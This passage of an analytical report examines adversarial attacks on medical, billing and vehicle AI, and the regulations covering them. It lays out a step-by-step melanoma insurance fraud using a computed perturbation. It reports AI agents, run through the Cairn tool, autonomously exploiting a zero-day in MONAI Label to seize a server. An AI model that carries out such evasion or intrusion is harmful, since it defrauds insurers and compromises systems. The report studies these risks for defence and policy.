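This is good evidence of motive but weaker evidence that anyone would use a perturbation, since upcoding already brings in money without one. Typos would be particularly ill-suited to upcoding. In Raja and Tuwani's experiment, typos worked by removing the evidence for correct codes, whereas an upcoder needs a specific, better-paid code to appear and can write a more serious diagnosis into the record.

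Road signs offer no comparable payoff. The usual scenario is someone who wants automated cars to crash.

### A melanoma fraud, step by step

One of the scenarios concerns the removal of moles. US dermatologists generally earn a fee for each procedure, and Finlayson and colleagues mention one in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. The fraud would develop like this:

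1. An insurer decides to pay for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier labels the photograph malignant.
2. A dishonest dermatologist who wants to remove a harmless mole sends in a photograph of another patient's melanoma.
3. The insurer starts using human audits or software to check that each photograph shows the right patient.
4. The dermatologist photographs the right patient's mole and adds a computed perturbation to the file. The photograph passes the identity check, the classifier labels the mole malignant, and the insurer pays.
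5. To be safe from human reviewers, the dermatologist does this only with borderline moles, on which experts would disagree anyway.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues reported in 2019 that many insurers were beginning to ask for images or text to support claims, but their example of an insurer requiring a melanoma classifier was hypothetical.

Computing the perturbation would also be harder than the scenario suggests, because the insurer would probably keep its model secret. The black-box attack in the technical paper relied on a substitute model with the same architecture and training data as the target, and the dermatologist might not be able to match these. The dermatologist could instead treat each accepted or rejected claim as a query to the model, but query attacks can take hundreds of attempts, and hundreds of claims for the same mole would attract attention.

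### Simpler ways to the same result

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask why an attacker would make only changes that people can't see. They couldn't find a compelling example of a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches, for example, alter the video to get past copyright filters, but they crop it or film a television screen because their viewers tolerate the visible changes.

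They make the same point about the altered stop sign. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Computed stickers take expertise and may not work on the car's actual system. Most of the patterns that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on production cars failed. Signs blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing ones anyway.

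Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker can deny a subtle change more easily, and that it may last longer before anyone notices. A sign lying on the ground endangers every driver, so somebody will probably report it, while a stickered sign that people can still read might stay up for weeks. But a change can have these advantages even if it is visible, as the stickers in the road experiments were, as long as people ignore it.

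In medicine, the equivalent shortcut is to submit another patient's scan. Finlayson and colleagues raised this objection themselves in the technical paper, and answered that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for images of the same person. Either check would make it hard to keep swapping scans. A perturbation doesn't need to change the features that identify the patient, so it should pass both.

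That answers the objection about swapped scans, but a fraudster could take other shortcuts that keep the patient's identity intact. For example, they could retouch the patient's own photograph until the mole looks malignant, much as the CT-GAN software added tumours to lung scans. The table shows which checks, including a signed hash from the camera, should catch each trick if the fraudster is competent.

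| Image submitted | Identity check | Auditor who reviews the diagnosis | Hash from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's melanoma | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| The patient's own mole, retouched to look malignant | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| The patient's own mole with a faint perturbation | Passes | Caught, unless the mole is borderline | Caught |

A retouched photograph passes every check that a perturbed one passes, and it also gets past the auditor. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar argument about face recognition at a guarded door, where an intruder would prefer a disguise that also fools the guard to glasses that fool only the software. The perturbation's main advantage is that the photograph still matches the mole the patient and the clinic's staff have seen. That could matter in a busy practice with honest employees, but it is a narrower case for perturbations than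 the one in the *Science* article.

### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers of machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

One case study by Apruzzese and colleagues used data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing sites, web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The researchers analysed these by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They then examined a small subset of the rest, in which the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

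This way of choosing pages could have missed computed attacks. The sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, but a strong attack can make a model confidently wrong, as white-box PGD did with the medical classifiers.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted theirs last. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's working time.

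The general argument is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. This should apply to hospitals and roads too, but the evidence comes from phishing and spam, where an attacker can discard a page that fails and make another. A dermatologist trying to fool a system with an image of one patient's mole has fewer options. The paper's title also makes a stronger claim than its findings support. In the slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, the answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, still cites the group's work as showing no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade such software.

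### Attack or workaround

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, a reply to the *Science* article, Slee (2019) argues that much of what looks like an attack may be an attempt to correct the model. A workaround is the reverse of an adversarial example because it changes an input the model would have got wrong so that the model gets it right. Laboratory researchers can tell the two apart because they know the correct labels. In a clinic, often nobody knows the correct answer for an individual patient, so the same edit could be a workaround or an adversarial example.

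Workarounds are common wherever software makes decisions about people. Slee cites research on welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter clients' details in ways that made an automated system reach the decisions they thought right. American doctors may feel a similar pressure. An article Slee quotes mentions the suggestion that some insurers routinely refuse claims they ought to pay, knowing that many patients and doctors won't have time to appeal. The doctor in the *Science* article who rewords a note to get a painkiller for a patient in real need is using a workaround in Slee's sense.

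Slee objects on practical grounds that the proposed safeguards favor insurers. Hashing medical data would stop doctors from correcting a model's mistakes as well as from committing fraud, and it would not stop insurers from manipulating the system themselves.

The complaint is more convincing for text and billing codes than for images. A doctor can defend "lumbago" as a true description of the patient, but computed noise doesn't describe anything. If the camera hashes each image, the doctor can still take another photograph or appeal the decision. Slee is right that the *Science* article concentrates on doctors and hospitals, though the earlier technical paper did include an insurer that perturbs retinal photographs.

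This disagreement also affects any count of incidents, since a doctor who sees an edit as a correction will not report it as an attack.

### What the incident records contain

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a confirmed adversarial perturbation used against a medical, driving or record-coding system in service, other than in tests by researchers. In such tests, researchers revealed real weaknesses in cars by using tape to make a Tesla misread a speed limit and posters to make car displays show false signs.

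Earlier searches also found no incidents. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. A summary of their article by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center added that adversarial examples in general had not yet had a significant impact outside research. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They presented this in February 2023, so it doesn't cover the almost four years since.

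### How much an empty record can show

The absence of reports is informative only if someone would have noticed and reported an attack. Suppose there have been n attacks, and each has an independent probability d of being recognised and made public. The probability that the record is still empty is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If half of all attacks became known, five attacks would all go unrecorded only 3% of the time, so an empty record would be good evidence that there had been very few. If only one in 100 became known, 100 attacks would all go unrecorded 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 to bring that below 5%. If nobody could recognise an attack, the record would be empty however many there had been.

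The chance of detection, d, is probably very low for faint perturbations in medical images, because the altered scan looks normal. A doctor who spots the wrong answer will most likely attribute it to ordinary software error, since these models make many mistakes without any attack. To prove tampering, an investigator would need the original file or a hash of it. In the melanoma fraud, the insurer has paid a claim that looks valid and has no particular reason to investigate.

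Attacks on road signs should be easier to discover than attacks used to defraud insurers, because stickers and posters stay where the attacker put them and investigators can examine the sign after a serious crash. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore better evidence that nobody has caused a serious crash this way than that nobody has defrauded an insurer. It is much weaker evidence that no altered sign has made a car display the wrong speed limit for a few seconds, since few drivers would report that.

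There may also have been few systems to attack. The fraud scenarios depend on a model whose output triggers a payment without human review, and the cars that McAfee tested didn't brake automatically for stop signs. If systems that act automatically on a model's output become common, the lack of reported incidents up to 2026 will be a poor guide to future risk. A low chance of detection means that the lack of reports can't rule out hidden attacks, but it isn't evidence that they are taking place.

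### A car wrapped to confuse surveillance cameras

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a test in August 2026 that was part of the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Security researcher Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, which sells number-plate readers. The pattern is meant to keep the software from recognising a vehicle, although the car still appears in the footage.

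Swearingen's program runs a pattern through detection software, changes the pattern if the software still recognises the object, and tries again. He has run about 31 million tests over the past year. He says the patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, and that the Flock test was also a success.

This was a staged demonstration, so it isn't an incident either. The pattern is also plainly visible, and the occupants of the car it covers want it there. It is meant to protect people from automated tracking, and if it works, a surveillance system fails to log a car. In the attacks on traffic signs, by contrast, the person at risk is a driver who doesn't know the sign has been altered.

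The wrap fits Gilmer and colleagues' view that attackers have little reason to keep their changes invisible. But it also shows that someone working from home will spend a year on computed patterns if the motive is strong enough. Covering the number plate would be far simpler, but it is generally illegal, and computed patterns become more attractive when the simple method is blocked. Identity checks on medical images could push fraudsters toward computed patterns in the same way.

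### The MONAI Label intrusion

The second case, from September 2026, involved real attackers and medical-imaging software but no perturbation. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described it in the report *Chinese-nexus actor's Cairn AI agents found a zero-day on their own*. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's developers have a fix. Cairn is an open-source program that directs AI agents to break into computer systems, normally to test their security. Amazon's investigators found the attackers' Cairn server open to the internet, with its instructions and history visible.

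Greig (2026) reports in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* that the operator gave the agents the network addresses of universities in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents chose their own methods, most of which failed. One attempt took 148 actions over 16 hours and failed. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords.

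The attackers' AI agents broke into a medical-imaging application. Amazon did not name it, but Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, used its maintainers' security notice to identify it as MONAI Label, a server that research teams use to label scans and train models. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) explains that the server by default required no login and didn't check that uploaded files stayed inside their storage folder. The agents went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they planted a file that Python, the programming language the server uses, runs whenever it starts. They then triggered a training job, which started Python and gave them full control of the machine.

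Greig reports that the attackers used the same flaw to breach a second university, while The Hacker News reports that Amazon believes this but has not confirmed it. The maintainers corrected the source code in October, but on 21 November there was still no fixed version to install. Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the flaw was on a list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

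The published accounts mention no altered scan, label or diagnosis. The compromised machine was a university server running research software, and the attackers' instructions concerned access rather than medicine. Changing scans or labels on such a server could corrupt the models researchers train there, but this would be data poisoning, which differs from perturbing the input to a trained model.

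The case does weaken the argument that outsiders can't reach medical images to attack them. Mirsky and colleagues needed physical access to a hospital to intercept its scans, whereas these attackers got in over the internet through an upload feature. But someone with full control of a server that runs a diagnostic model would rarely need a perturbation, because they could replace the image, the model or its output. Perturbations are more useful to people such as the dermatologist, who can submit an image but can't alter the system that processes it.

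Gilmer, Apruzzese and their colleagues base their arguments on how difficult each kind of attack is, which AI agents may also change. Computing a perturbation takes expertise that few fraudsters have, but the operator of Cairn supplied only targets and a goal, and the agents worked out the rest. Agents that can find an unknown software flaw could probably also train a substitute model and run PGD on it. That would make perturbations easier to produce for people without technical skills, though the same agents could also retouch a photograph or write a false note.

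## What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators can require manufacturers to prepare for attacks that nobody has yet recorded. Several rules for medical devices and cars now cover deliberate attempts to fool a model. How much these rules demand depends on whether they are binding yet and whether anyone has set a test method and a passing result.

### How NIST classifies evasion

The NIST taxonomy of 2025 is voluntary and sets no tests, but it provides a common vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For models that classify or predict, there are three main classes:

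- In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a finished model so that its output is wrong.
- In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself.
- In a privacy attack, the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data.

An altered scan, a stickered stop sign and a misspelled discharge summary are all evasion attacks. NIST lists attacks on generative models separately, and false text that an attacker plants in a surgical video counts as indirect prompt injection if a model will process the video. A hospital's vision-language model could face both kinds of attack through the same camera, so a manufacturer that tests only for evasion would miss prompt injection.

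### The FDA's guidance on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), a final guidance document, sets out the security evidence the FDA would like to see. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers may use a different approach if it satisfies the law.

The law behind it, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is binding. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA considers a device with even a USB port able to connect, so nearly all diagnostic imaging software should qualify. The manufacturer must have a plan for vulnerabilities that emerge after sale, provide patches, list the software's components and maintain processes that give "reasonable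 assurance" of security. It must also submit whatever information FDA requires to check this, so a reviewer could presumably ask how a model performs under attack.

The tests that FDA recommends include malformed inputs, scans for known vulnerabilities and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the product. The list doesn't mention searching for adversarial examples, but FDA's distinction between software testing and security testing is relevant to them because it matches the difference between probabilistic and worst-case robustness. A manufacturer may decide not to fix a defect in ordinary software testing because it is unlikely to cause trouble, but the same defect may need fixing in security testing because an attacker can trigger it on purpose.

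FDA considers some device changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity and lets manufacturers submit less security documentation for them. One of its examples is a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. Retraining a diagnostic model could fit that description, yet it can make the model much easier or harder to fool. FDA may have had conventional algorithms in mind.

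A separate FDA draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists "model evasion" among the risks. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain why their security tests suit the risks of their model, and should carry out at least penetration testing and fuzz testing.

Fuzz testing feeds a program large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. It is a poor way to find adversarial examples because a perturbed X-ray is a valid file. A model could pass fuzz testing and still misclassify every image under projected gradient descent (PGD). Penetration testers could run PGD, but only if the manufacturer includes the model's predictions in the test's scope.

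In the draft, FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns to protect against evasion. It also wants manufacturers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy from adversarial training. This explanation is useful because adversarial training can cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents when attacks are rare. The input checks should catch corrupt files and missing values, but they can miss a faint perturbation that leaves the image looking normal. FDA mentions cryptographic hashes as a protection against poisoning, and signed hashes from the scanner would also stop many evasion attacks.

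The draft is marked "Not for Implementation". FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for the 2026 fiscal year but did not finish it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. As of early December 2026, FDA does not seem to have issued a final version.

Rules for generative models are at an earlier stage. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after sale. For more detail on possible attacks, manufacturers can turn to AAMI CR515:2025, which Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes as guidance on threat modelling for machine-learning devices.

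A hospital comparing products will find little public information. FDA posts summaries of most authorised devices, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets, and the draft puts the security evidence in a different part of the application. No public summary is widely known to give a device's accuracy under PGD or any other computed attack. One may exist among the more than a thousand authorised AI devices, and some manufacturers may have run such tests without publishing the results.

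### The EU's medical device rules and Article 15

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, considering risk management and information security, and to specify protections against unauthorised access. It doesn't mention adversarial examples. An assessor could argue that the state of the art now includes testing for them, but a manufacturer could reasonably reply that there is no agreed way to do so.

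The EU's AI Act explicitly covers adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" systems, which face the strictest duties short of a ban. Paragraph 4 covers accidental problems and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs.

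Article 15 requires systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no numbers. Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Article 13 may be more useful to buyers, because it requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested.

Paragraph 5 also begins by requiring resistance to "unauthorised third parties", but the dishonest dermatologist in the melanoma fraud is an authorised user who submits a doctored photograph through the normal channel. The paragraph probably still covers this case, because its later reference to adversarial examples has no such restriction, but a manufacturer could dispute that.

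Most diagnostic imaging software will be high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category includes AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of medical devices, if the device rules require an outside body to assess them, as they do for most software that informs a diagnosis. A general assistant does not become high-risk just because a doctor uses it, because the classification depends on the purpose the developer intends.

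Article 15 does not bind any of these systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices.

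Older products are exempt for longer. A company that sells the first unit of a diagnostic program in July 2028 can still sell the same design in 2030 without meeting Article 15. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so a manufacturer might hesitate to make one even if it would make the model more robust.

The European Union also allowed for exemptions where product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must specify them by August 2027. An exemption for adversarial examples would be hard to justify based on the Medical Device Regulation, which covers security only in general terms.

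### Cars

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars. EU vehicle law is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by that section. The EU expects to add requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 to vehicle law "in due course".

The main binding text is UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. The manufacturer must first show that it has a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. Then, for each vehicle type, it must assess the risks, put protections in place and test them. The approval authority checks the result with its own tests, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated high.

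It isn't clear whether a sticker on a stop sign counts as a cyber risk under Regulation 155. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection of electrical or electronic components from cyber threats, and an attacker who alters a sign never touches the car. The closest item in its list of threats is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that aren't on the list, so an authority could require them to consider altered signs. Altered signs might still go untested if the manufacturer rates them as a low risk.

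The United States does not apply Regulation 155, and manufacturers there certify their own cars. But its voluntary guidance is more specific than the regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2022 best practices on vehicle cybersecurity recommend that manufacturers consider modified road signs and inputs that trigger false detections by machine-learning systems.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. A manufacturer that follows it works out what the AI component must do for the car to be safe, chooses data and tests to match, and uses the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument could have to address the component's sensitivity to small changes in a sign. Each manufacturer chooses its own tests and acceptable error rates, so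 two companies could both follow the specification with very different evidence about altered signs. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity engineering.

Since July 2024, another EU rule has required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which recognises the speed limit, compares the car's speed with it and alerts the driver to speeding. The system can get the limit from a camera, a map or both. It can alert the driver with a sound, a vibration or resistance in the accelerator pedal, or it can gently reduce the car's speed. The driver must always be able to override it by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch it off until the next time the car starts.

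The override limits what an attacker can achieve. If the car reads a 30 km/h sign as 80, the driver loses a warning, and if it reads 80 as 30, the driver gets a needless warning or some resistance from the pedal. Both errors carry some risk, but neither forces the car to speed or brake hard. The rule doesn't cover stop signs, and the override doesn't protect against a separate cruise control that adopts the same false limit, as in McAfee's test of the Tesla.

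### Software that only assigns billing codes

Almost none of these rules apply to medical coding software. In the United States, Congress excluded software for the administrative support of health care facilities, expressly including the processing of billing information, from the definition of a medical device. FDA's guidance on devices therefore doesn't apply to a program that only turns discharge summaries into ICD codes. The result is much the same in the EU, where a program must have a medical purpose to be a medical device.

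Annex III of the AI Act could still make such software high-risk, since it lists uses rather than products. These include deciding who is eligible for public health services, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in health insurance. Coding a completed hospital stay is not on the list. If an insurer used the codes to set someone's premium, the pricing system would be high-risk but the coding software probably would not, even though its errors would affect the premium.

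From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require basic security and updates for most software sold as a product. US hospitals must protect electronic records from improper alteration, and anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to a government health programme risks heavy penalties. None of these general laws requires a developer to test whether 30 typos would change the codes. Protection against improper alteration also does little about typos made by the doctor who wrote the note, who is allowed to edit it.

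Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what the developer intends it to do. If a hospital's coding model also alerted doctors to a possible missed diagnosis, that function could count as a medical device. The insurer's melanoma classifier in the fraud scenario is a harder case, because it makes a diagnosis from an image but only to decide on a payment.

### Named risks and measurable tests

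| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of inputs designed to fool a model |
|---|---|---|
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Non-binding, but explains a binding law | Not among the recommended tests |
| FDA draft on AI software | Draft | Named, with suggested defences |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Not named |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 | Named |
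| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in the EU | Sensor manipulation named, altered signs not |
| US vehicle best practices | Voluntary | Altered signs named |
| EU intelligent speed assistance | Binding | Not named |

None of these sets a minimum accuracy under attack. The clearest pass mark is for speed assistance systems, which must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test on real roads, but that test measures ordinary errors. If an altered sign made a car show the wrong limit for 2 km of a 400 km drive, the car's score would fall by half a percentage point, so it could pass easily despite misreading that sign every time. Even the worst car in Thatcham's test would have met the 90% requirement.

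A single perturbation budget written into law would not suit every kind of medical image, and requiring tests against one fixed attack would reward defences that stop only that attack. Words such as "appropriate" allow requirements to vary with the type of image and attack, but they also allow a manufacturer to comply with a paragraph in a risk assessment.

Regulators could specify what a manufacturer has to report about evasion tests. FDA already recommends that penetration test reports cover the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the work, the methods and the results. A similar report on evasion would give the perturbation budget, what the attacker knew, whether the attack was adapted to the defence, and the model's accuracy before and after the attack. The standards being prepared for the AI Act could require such a report without setting a pass mark, and buyers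 could then compare products.
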